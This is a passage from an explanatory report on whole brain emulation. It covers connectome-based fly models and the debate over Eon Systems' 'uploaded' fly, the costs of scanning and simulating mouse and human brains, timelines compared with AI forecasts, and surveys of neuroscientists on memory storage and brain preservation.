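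Suppose neuron A has 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest at −52 mV, and A fires once. When the signal arrives, g jumps to 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV. B's voltage begins to rise at (27.5 − 0) / 20, or about 1.4 mV per ms, so one millisecond later it is about −50.6 mV. By then g has fallen by about 27.5 / 5 = 5.5 mV, to 22 mV, and the rise has slowed to about 1 mV per ms. Solving the equations exactly shows that B's voltage peaks at −47.7 mV after about 9 ms, below the −45 mV threshold, and then decays back toward rest. If a second neuron with 100 synapses onto B had fired at the same moment as A, B would have reached the threshold in about 4 ms and fired.

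The map provides the number of synapses, and software predicts from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Shiu and colleagues chose only the 0.275 mV value themselves and took the other values from earlier research.

### Tests on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations after the team shuffled those strengths.

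They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies engineered so that light would switch on the chosen cells.

| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Answering "no extension" every time would have scored 87 percent, because most types have no effect. The model's predictions of extension are better evidence, because 10 of the 11 were correct.

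The model also unexpectedly predicted that Ir94e taste neurons, which had seemed to attract flies to salt, would suppress the proboscis response unless the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on real flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

In the grooming tests, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae each had many synapses onto a neuron that triggers cleaning. The model predicted that only one group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 percent were consistent with the experiments. Without the test of 106 cell types, the figure was 84 percent.

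Most of the revealing errors came from what the model omits. Real neurons are often already active, but the model's are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting one that has no other input changes nothing. One cell type that the model got wrong appears to depend on neuropeptides, which the model lacks. It also has no gap junctions, hunger or learning. Its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit, so it doesn't meet the requirement for different types of cell. Still, it often identified the intermediate neurons correctly as well as the final movement, so it captures some of the brain's internal workings in these two circuits.

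### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, led work on the brain model and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report.

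The 91 percent figure matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu and colleagues' paper, which tested a brain model without a body. It does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, Human Progress' repost of Eon's announcement, gives the brain model's accuracy as 95 percent, which matches only the result of the test of 106 cell types.

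Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the demonstration works. The software repeats four steps every 15 ms:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
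4. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. About 15,000 other neurons in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, help turn commands into leg movements. Eon used a handful of the descending neurons and none from the nerve cord. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body, and they call the visual activity shown in the video "decorative" because it barely influences what the simulated fly does.

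*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published soon afterwards, argues that a simple script could replace the brain model. The script would make the fly groom when there was dust, eat when there was sugar and otherwise walk forward, and the video would look much the same. Eon's own description, in which trained controllers produce the detailed movements, supports this objection.

Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, Shiu and colleagues had already partly uploaded a fly in 2024, as had anyone else who built a model from real wiring. Shiu was more cautious. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised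 the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that lifelike movement can be misleading. They connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of a worm, which has no legs. Signals from the body went to the worm's sensory neurons at random. A separate artificial network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into fly leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although the worm's brain could not contain instructions for walking like a fly.

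Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but they did not test one. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. Even so, the experiment shows that a convincing walk is very poor evidence of a faithful copy of a brain. Eon's fly usefully demonstrates how to connect existing models, but it is not an emulation of a fly.

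### Adding the nerve cord

The FlyWire map stops at the neck. Two newer maps include the nerve cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the senses to the muscles' motor neurons. *Nature* published one of a female fly in June 2026. It shows that control of behaviour is spread across many local circuits, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the other, a map of a male published in September, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Comparing the two will help researchers find out how much wiring varies between individuals.

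Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a model of 172,433 cells from the female map. They kept Shiu and colleagues' neuron rule and values and did no training. Before connecting a body, they tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, each against a pass mark set in advance. Seven passed, and those seven stopped working when the team rewired the network at random, as they should if they depend on the wiring.

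The model's failures help show what the map lacks. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through electrical connections called gap junctions, which the map does not record. The model's giant fibre could not activate the jump's motor neuron until the team added an electrical connection by hand. Some steering neurons also turned the simulated fly the wrong way when the rest of the network was quiet, because they work partly by reducing activity on one side of the body and there was none to reduce.

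In a simulated body, the fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources placed behind obstacles, compared with 18 percent when its connections were randomly rewired. Eon's demonstration lacked this comparison, but the result is less impressive than it sounds because a handwritten rule steered the fly, turning it according to the difference in smell between its left and right sides. The network supplied one number, which set how strongly the odour attracted or repelled the fly. In a smaller arena, Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the brain region that supplies this number, and the fly found no food. When they fixed the number at 1.44, close to its usual value, the fly found every source again, so a constant worked as well as the real wiring.

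The model could also learn, up to a point. Minnick and colleagues weakened certain synapses whenever the fly received a simulated punishment, as happens in real flies. After punishment paired with an odour, all 20 simulated flies avoided the odour, but they also avoided it after punishment alone, so they had not learned to connect the two. About two-thirds of the cells that normally represent smells were active all the time, whereas only 5 to 10 percent respond to an odour in a real fly. The simulated flies learned correctly only after the team cut one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength, a correction the team could not have derived from the wiring map.

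Minnick and colleagues' model is closer to an emulation than Eon's fly, because it includes the nerve cord and because they tested what the wiring contributes. But it still treats almost every neuron alike, and the rules for steering and walking come from outside the network.

### Fish and mice

A zebrafish larva has fewer neurons than a fruit fly, but its brain has about twice the volume. It is a vertebrate, and because it is transparent, researchers can watch most of its brain at work through a microscope. They usually use proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. This method takes between 1 and 30 images a second, often too few to separate individual spikes, and the fish usually has to be held still.

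Existing models reproduce particular abilities, such as holding the eyes steady or swimming along with a moving background, but none reproduces the whole brain. Januszewski and Jain report that a fully checked map of the fish's brain is on its way, and that their team has released a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, which combines the wiring and activity of the same animal. This is more useful than another wiring map because researchers can see what a known circuit did.

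The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. Published in 2025, it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software detected. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that scientists had long thought such a map impossible.

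No model of this piece could meet the minimum for a whole-brain emulation, because many of its inputs come from parts of the brain outside the map. The rest of the mouse brain contains nearly 600 times as many neurons as this piece, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent anyone from recording them all in the foreseeable future. For mammals, researchers would therefore have to work out much of each neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. They first need to show that this works in worms, flies or fish.

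### The Blue Brain and Human Brain projects

Two large European projects started with mammal brains. The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 said researchers could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. The project's best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex.

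The neurons in that model were far more detailed than those in Shiu and colleagues' fly model. But the team had no complete wiring map, so it used partial measurements and statistical rules to generate plausible connections. The model resembled rat cortex in general but did not copy any particular rat's brain. The project ended in 2024 without modeling a whole mouse or human brain at that level of detail.

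The European Union chose to fund Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, for ten years from 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its aims and management. The project then changed its leadership and put more emphasis on shared tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced detailed brain atlases and a research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulation that worked like a human brain.

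Another reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failed mega-project and takes it as a warning that more biological detail does not necessarily produce a working or informative model. That is a fair lesson about priorities, and Markram's ten-year forecast was clearly wrong. The two projects are weaker evidence about whether emulation is possible, because neither had a complete map of the brain it was meant to model.

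### The missing parts and a better test

Recorded neural activity is probably the most important missing part. Without it, researchers can't tell whether leaving out a neuropeptide or simplifying a cell's shape has made the model inaccurate. They often also need to activate or silence particular neurons and see what changes, because many different models can fit the same recording.

Chemical signalling comes next because it changes how the same circuit behaves when an animal is hungry, frightened or ready to mate. Whether a model needs to learn depends on its purpose. A model that can't learn can still help scientists study a reflex, but a copy of a person that could not form new memories would be severely disabled. A body matters because movement changes what the senses receive. Minnick and colleagues turned their fly to face a slightly different way and replayed its earlier leg commands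 without sensory feedback. It reached 2 percent of the odour sources, compared with 94 percent when it had feedback.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that reaching food is also the wrong test of an emulation, because a model could do so without matching the original brain's inner workings. The foundation also asks whether a model contains a particular individual's memories.

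A convincing test could use one trained fly and an untrained fly for comparison:

1. Researchers teach one fly to avoid an odour that the other does not avoid, and record as much of both brains' activity as they can.
2. They scan both brains and build a model of each, without telling the modellers which fly had the training.
3. The models face the odour, and then situations that the modellers did not use to adjust them. Their internal activity and behaviour should differ from the real flies' by no more than a fly differs from itself on repeated trials.
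4. Researchers silence the same neurons in the models and in similar living flies, and check that the effects match.
5. They repeat the tests with shuffled wiring, which should fail.

The scan would have captured a memory if the trained fly's model were the only one to avoid the odour. Nobody has published such a result for any animal. Nobody tested the memories of the flies used for existing models before scanning them, and Minnick and colleagues produced the avoidance in their model by training the model itself. Before Eon's announcement, many fly neuroscientists thought that uploading a fly was probably decades away, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Decades would leave plenty of time before 2226, but uploading a fly would still be very far from uploading a person.

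## What scanning and running a human brain would require

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's and at least 15 million times the volume. The roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom has three steps, which are scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and running the model. Nobody knows how much detail the model has to include, and the difficulty of all three steps depends on that.

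### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible unless, at some level above individual atoms, a model of the brain can leave out everything smaller. They call this property scale separation. Programmers rely on it when they make a new computer run an old machine's software. They copy the old machine's stored bits and the rules for changing them, and ignore the electric currents, which affect the program only through the bits. Turbulent water lacks scale separation, so nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the tiny ones.

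They describe eleven possible levels, six of which appear below. The last column gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy a computer able to run a human brain in real time. It assumes that computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every 3.7 years (the trend for supercomputers before 2008) or every 6.4 years (the trend for ordinary computers).

| Level | What the model adds | Memory, terabytes | Operations per second | Earliest year |
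|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Neurons, connections and firing | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins | 10 million | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where protein complexes sit in the cell | 1 billion | 10^30 | 2063–2119 |
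| Single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 310 trillion | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

Each computing figure is the number of simulated parts times the operations per part in each step times the steps per second. For electrophysiology, 10^15 compartments (small sections of neurons) times 1,000 operations times 10,000 steps gives 10^22 operations per second. For the spiking network, 10^15 connections times 10 operations times 1,000 steps gives 10^19, which is higher than the listed figure and would make its dates four to six years later.

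Most of the experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop thought that a level of detail between a spiking network and the metabolome would be enough. Two thought that the first emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes, because nobody would yet know what could safely be left out. Even the date in the last row is before 2226, but it depends on computing improving at a steady exponential rate for nearly two centuries, which is very hard to believe. The dates in the first three rows depend on the trend lasting for decades.

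### Scanning

The images must be sharp enough to follow the thinnest fibres. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the necessary size of a voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, at a few tens of nanometres or less. Zanichelli and colleagues mostly plan for 10 nanometres. At that size, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels, which take up 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) at two bytes each.

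| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | More than 50 million | About 250 billion | 100–1,000 trillion |
| Brain volume | 0.04–0.08 mm³ | About 500 mm³ | About 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images, petabytes | About 0.1 | 1,000 | 2.4 million |

The mouse synapse count is a rough extrapolation from the mapped piece of visual cortex, where Princeton University (2025) reports more than half a billion connections per cubic millimetre. The largest human sample imaged at this level of detail was taken during epilepsy surgery. It is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

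Raw images of a whole human brain would take up about 15 percent of the world's digital storage, which one estimate put at 16 million petabytes for 2025. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which could reduce the brain images to about 19,000 petabytes.

Scanning time is a bigger problem. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once, and twenty of them would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so one microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan it. Finishing in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes at $0.5 million to $10 million each, and only a handful of facilities in the world own several.

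Expansion microscopy may be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which enlarges features that would otherwise be too small for an ordinary light microscope. At 16-fold expansion in every direction, a human brain would fill about five cubic metres. Dyes can also mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain this way in 6.5 hours. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take about 890,000 years of microscope time, but the team used a standard, relatively inexpensive instrument.

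A different light microscope, costing $175,000 to $250,000, records voxels 56 times as fast, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. A microscope with this speed and the finer resolution would cut the time one machine needs to about 16,000 years. Enough machines to finish in one year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, before paying for staff, chemicals, storage and repeated rounds of staining. Nobody has built such a microscope, but the calculation shows how much the price of a scan depends on the method.

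Researchers are preparing to scan a whole human brain at lower resolution. SYNAPSE, a group of X-ray laboratories in Asia and the Pacific, has reached one cubic millimetre per minute, a speed that would cover a brain in a little over two years. Its resolution of 300 nanometres is enough to map cells and long fibres but not synapses.

### Interpreting the scan

The software that traces neurons through the images sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Correcting a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while correcting just the nearby branches of a large mouse cortical neuron's axon takes about 40 hours.

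The next task is to work out how each neuron behaves. Researchers cannot record every neuron in a living brain, in either humans or mice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single probe has recorded only about 100 human neurons at once. Researchers will therefore have to infer most of the neurons' behaviour from structure, and there is some evidence that they can. In one part of the mouse cortex, researchers measured the strength of synapses electrically before imaging them, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength.

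The rules of learning will probably be harder to infer. Long-term changes in synapses take hours or days and involve many interacting molecules. A scan destroys the tissue, so it records each synapse only once and cannot show how that synapse would have changed. Researchers will have to get the rules from other experiments, and small errors in the rules could gradually make a copy think and remember differently from the original.

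### What a wiring map would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives its figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading, with the project taking up to 17 years. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 emulation report, remembers finding brain emulation absurd after seeing these numbers. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a rival method, adapts the same estimate and includes $400 million a year for two years of aligning the images and tracing neurons by computer.

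The simplest way to extend this to a human brain is to multiply each cost by the difference in size.

| Step | Mouse | Multiplied by | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 2,400 (volume) | $480–720 billion |
| Alignment and tracing | $800 million | 2,400 (volume) | $1.9 trillion |
| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion | 1,230 (neurons) | $9–26 trillion |

The total is $11 trillion to $28 trillion, and it depends on these assumptions:

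- Equipment, wages and methods stay as they were in 2023, with no discount for working on a huge scale.
- Imaging and tracing costs rise in proportion to volume, and proofreading in proportion to the number of neurons. Human brains have about twice as much tissue per neuron as mouse brains, so if proofreading also depended on volume, its cost would double.
- The team scans one brain and loses no tissue.
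- The price covers only the wiring. It leaves out protein labels, recordings of activity and the work of building a model.

Wellcome estimates that manually proofreading the mouse brain map would take about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. No government would pay for the same work on a human brain, so a human map depends on automating most of it.

### Savings from automated proofreading

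Automation has already made proofreading much faster. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. It proposes ways of joining neuron fragments, and a second model rejects results that do not look like real neurons. Its developers measured an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed, from an implied 800 to 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour.

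If these are hours of human work, a mouse brain would now take about 3,700 person-years of proofreading instead of 310,000. A human brain would still take 9 million person-years, and two more improvements of the same size would reduce that to about 1,300. The 84-fold gain comes from high-quality images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it still has to be confirmed on other data. They also report that better imaging and software made proofreading a difficult type of axon in mouse hippocampus five times as efficient.

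E11 Bio's method makes neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination, which works like a barcode. In mice, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as tracing with a single colour. Neurons must make the proteins before the scan, so someone who wanted a copy would have to receive the viruses while alive. Existing viruses reach only a minority of neurons.

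With PATHFINDER's saving applied to the earlier table, human proofreading would cost between $100 billion and $310 billion, and imaging and computer tracing would be the largest costs. Schons is more optimistic about those as well, and estimates about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each one after it. The $100 billion estimate multiplies the cost of a mouse map, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, by 1,000.

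The longer record also suggests that cost alone will not prevent a human map before 2226. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 1986, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the cost has fallen tenfold roughly every 17 years. Proofreading a rodent neuron by older methods costs about $1,000, and a billion-dollar human map requires a total cost of about one cent per neuron. Closing that gap takes five tenfold reductions, which would be complete around 2110 at the historical rate. PATHFINDER's gain, if it carries over, provides almost two of those reductions. The trend mixes different animals and rests on very few projects, but even at half the historical rate, costs would reach the target before 2200.

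### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two fairly simple models. One uses the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule as the fly model. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with ion channels and has synapses that weaken with use and then recover. Even the second model needs only about 430 billion compartments for a human brain, compared with 10^15 in the electrophysiology row above, so it needs far less computing power.

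By one estimate, a simulated fly brain fits on one graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI), a mouse brain needs a small cluster, and a human brain needs one of the largest AI data centres. Schons puts the human requirement at about 20,000 GPUs, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 10^19 operations per second. El Capitan, an existing American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of memory.

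The chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. Processing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates multiply the speeds by about 59,000, 110 and 29. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs and, largely because of slow links, needed about ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity. The team had inferred the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one of its own members and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The experiment was meant to test the hardware, not to copy that person's mind.

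Better software could eliminate much of this computation. A standard simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, even though many human neurons fire only about once a second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, so a synapse that receives one signal a second needs one update instead of 10,000. Each update is more complicated and the computer must track a vast queue of signals, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect the total computation to fall by several orders of magnitude.

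Simulating a body and its surroundings would add very little to the computing power required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain would take.

If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. At the rates of improvement in the roadmap, the cost would fall to $10 an hour in 13 to 23 years. The cost of running a model is therefore unlikely to prevent human emulation by 2226, unless the model needs molecular detail. But both 2025 models leave out long-term learning and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave, so neither could form lasting new memories.

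### Computing power to match a brain

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10^16, mostly because they measure different things. Sandberg and Bostrom collected many of them, including these:

| Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Scale up from programs that do the retina's job | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Count signals crossing synapses | 10^14 to 10^18 |
| Count proteins as computing elements | 10^23 |
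| Count switching in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells | 10^28 |

Moravec used the retina method, which estimates how much computing a machine needs to produce the same result. The other methods count the brain's parts, on the assumption that each does useful computing. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several approaches and concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. That is one ten-thousandth of what Schons allows for running a simple emulation.

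A machine can match an ability without copying how the brain produces it. Someone multiplying two six-digit numbers in their head uses a large part of the brain for a minute or more, while a chip needs only a few operations. An emulation of that person would have to simulate all the neurons involved and would be just as slow at arithmetic. It would also have to run the cerebellum, most of which an AI accountant would not need. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons and is best known for coordinating movement.

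At the roadmap's rates, computing prices would take 15 to 26 years to fall enough to offset a 10,000-fold difference in computing needs. Hardware for human-level AI should therefore become affordable well before hardware for an emulation, although developers still have to find the software for the AI.

### Whether AI will speed up the research

AI might also shorten the research itself. Schons expects a great deal of help with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue. A simple formula shows the difficulty:

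total time = L + R / s

L is the time taken by laboratory work, R is the time everything AI can speed up would take without it, and s is the speed-up. Suppose a programme would take 20 years without AI, with 8 in the laboratory and 12 spent on analysis, programming and planning. If AI makes the second part ten times as fast, the total falls to 9.2 years. A thousandfold speed-up would reduce it to just over 8 years.

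The formula treats laboratory time as fixed, which is probably too pessimistic over several decades. One expansion protocol takes only four or five days from preserving the tissue to the final image. Scanning projects take years mostly because there are too few microscopes and experiments fail. Machines that could design and build equipment and run laboratories could work on thousands of samples at once and choose better experiments. They would still have to wait for chemical reactions, and for animals to learn and age.

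No one has measured AI's effect on the whole emulation process. The measured savings are in proofreading and data compression. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast is about software research, where experiments run on computers.

### Which comes first

Schons gives optimistic dates for emulation, assuming that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. A convincing mouse emulation would come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons allows for costs ten times higher and delays of 20 to 50 years in the human case, extending the range to about 2100. The human budget is lower than the $100 billion that a first wiring map would cost at current equipment prices, so Schons must be assuming that those prices will fall.

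Emulation could come before machines far beyond human ability only if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it, and if emulation also received much more money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Some supporters want it early because an AI modelled on a human brain might share human values. Schons started with that hope but has become less certain of it because AI is moving so fast.

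Human-level AI and human brain emulation could arrive at about the same time if AI develops slowly. Overall, the LEAP panel gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the late 2050s, about ten years after Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. But the AI Futures Project expects machines to surpass the best human researchers around 2027 or 2028, when emulation research will probably still focus on fish and flies. If that forecast is even roughly right, emulation will come after human-level AI.

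Even very capable machines would need time to produce a trustworthy copy, because they would first have to build the microscopes, work out the rules of learning and test the whole process on animals. If they scanned a person and later found they had not recorded an important protein, they could not scan the brain again, because the first scan would have destroyed it. A careful programme would first copy trained mice, and perhaps monkeys, and watch the copies long enough to see whether their memories and habits lasted. That might take a few years, or much longer if the rules of learning are hard to work out.

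Advanced AI therefore seems most likely to come before emulation, which fits a forecast that machines will match people and *then* people will copy themselves. The order partly depends on how human-level AI is defined. By Bostrom's threshold, an emulation that could do most human jobs would itself be a human-level machine, so copying could not come first. Copying could come first under HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, because a copy costing $40,000 an hour would not qualify.

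Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from the data of many individuals. Such an emulation could fulfil the forecast's first claim but not its second. Schons considers copying a particular person a further, more speculative step, and the dates and budgets above do not include it.

The forecast is less certain if "then" also means "as a result". Advanced machines could make copying much cheaper, but they could also do any work that people might have wanted copies for. In that case, demand for copies would depend on more personal motives, such as the wish to live longer. However, if such machines arrived early, such as by 2060, more than 160 years would remain to develop and test scanning.

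## What neuroscientists and doctors expect

A scan of a dead brain can copy a person only if the tissue still holds that person's memories and character. Neuroscientists are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether it would. Since 2024, two teams have surveyed neuroscientists, and one of the teams has also surveyed doctors. The typical neuroscientist's date for a human emulation is 2125, a century before the deadline, but neuroscientists disagree sharply about whether a preserved brain would contain enough information to build one.

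### Where the brain keeps long-term memories

Surgeons sometimes cool a patient so deeply that the heart stops and the brain shows no electrical activity. Patients can spend half an hour in this state and recover fully, with their memories intact. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, take this as evidence that long-term memories depend on lasting physical structure rather than continuous activity. Experiments with drugs that stop cells making new proteins support the same conclusion. The drugs disrupt a memory if they act during training or soon afterwards, but they don't affect recall if they act six or more days later.

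Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In 2012 a team made mice recall a particular fear by using light to activate neurons it had tagged earlier. Other teams have since erased memories, created artificial ones and linked separate ones.

These experiments show which cells matter but not which features of the cells hold the information. Besides the strength of synapses, the candidates include new synapses, chemical changes inside neurons, how easily each neuron fires, and the insulation around axons. In cooled brain tissue, many of the tiny spines that carry synapses disappear, then grow back when the tissue warms up. Since patients' memories survive deep cooling, memories may not be stored only in the spines' positions. Memory researchers have no equivalent of the genetic code, in which three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein.

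### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

A well-known 2016 review claimed a "clear consensus" that particular groups of synapses store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this claim between August and October 2024 by surveying engram experts, who had published on the physical basis of memory, and researchers who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

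| | Engram experts | COSYNE neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Completed every required question | 25 | 205 |
| Payment | $75 | $20 |

Overall, 70.5 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. A majority also said that extracting a memory would require locating at least some individual molecules. The two answers are compatible because a synapse's strength depends partly on molecules such as receptors. The second answer also suggests that a wiring map alone would not be enough.

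Respondents were more divided about whether a memory could be read from brain structure. They were asked to assume very advanced science and a complete snapshot of a brain, down to its molecules. Under those assumptions, 45.6 percent agreed that it would be possible in theory to read out one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, and 32.1 percent disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 percent chose measurements of changing neural activity and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

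### Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation

The next questions concerned an existing technique. Ordinary cryopreservation fills the brain with cryoprotectants, chemicals that prevent ice from forming, but they draw water out of the cells and shrink the brain to about half its size. Neuroscience laboratories avoid the shrinkage by using chemical fixatives, but fixed tissue slowly changes in storage. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which the company 21st Century Medicine published in 2015, combines the two methods. In animals it has four steps:

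1. With the animal under deep anaesthesia, pumps take over from the heart so that the blood vessels can carry chemicals throughout the brain.
2. The pumps deliver glutaraldehyde, a fixative that locks proteins in place. Decay almost stops within minutes, and after an hour the brain could stay at room temperature for days without significant change. This step kills the animal.
3. Over several hours, technicians add increasing concentrations of ethylene glycol, a cryoprotectant, as The Register's *Boffins freeze brains, then thaw them* (2016) describes. Because fixation has already stopped the decay, they can do this slowly enough to prevent shrinkage.
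4. They cool the brain to −135 °C, at which it becomes solid like glass, without ice crystals.

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* also explains that glutaraldehyde keeps many proteins, including ion channels, in their original positions. The electrical and chemical differences across cell membranes disappear. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Biostasis* that fixation also alters molecules in ways that would be very hard to reverse. The tissue therefore cannot currently be revived, but an emulation would need only the information in it.

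The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded the company prizes for preserving a rabbit brain and then a pig brain. The foundation's president, Kenneth Hayworth, watched the pig brain being rewarmed and took samples away for three-dimensional electron microscopy. According to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, the synapses looked as good as those in ordinary laboratory samples, and the neurons' fibres appeared traceable. The listed image volumes total less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, but they are more informative than their size suggests because they came from pseudo-randomly chosen places in several sections. Nobody has checked a whole brain or recovered a memory from one.

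Results in people have been much worse, because the law requires teams to wait until the patient is dead. Nectome, which sells brain preservation, describes its attempts to adapt the method in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026). Its animal experiments suggest that preservation must begin within about twelve minutes of the heart stopping. A pig brain preserved within that window looked traceable, but Nectome's best human brain did not look traceable to Hayworth. Its preservation had begun about 90 minutes after death. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a brain removed 20 hours after death, in which synapses were still visible but the tissue around them was extensively damaged.

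### Whether structure is enough

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues told respondents to assume that preservation had worked perfectly, then asked how likely it was that the following would be possible in theory.

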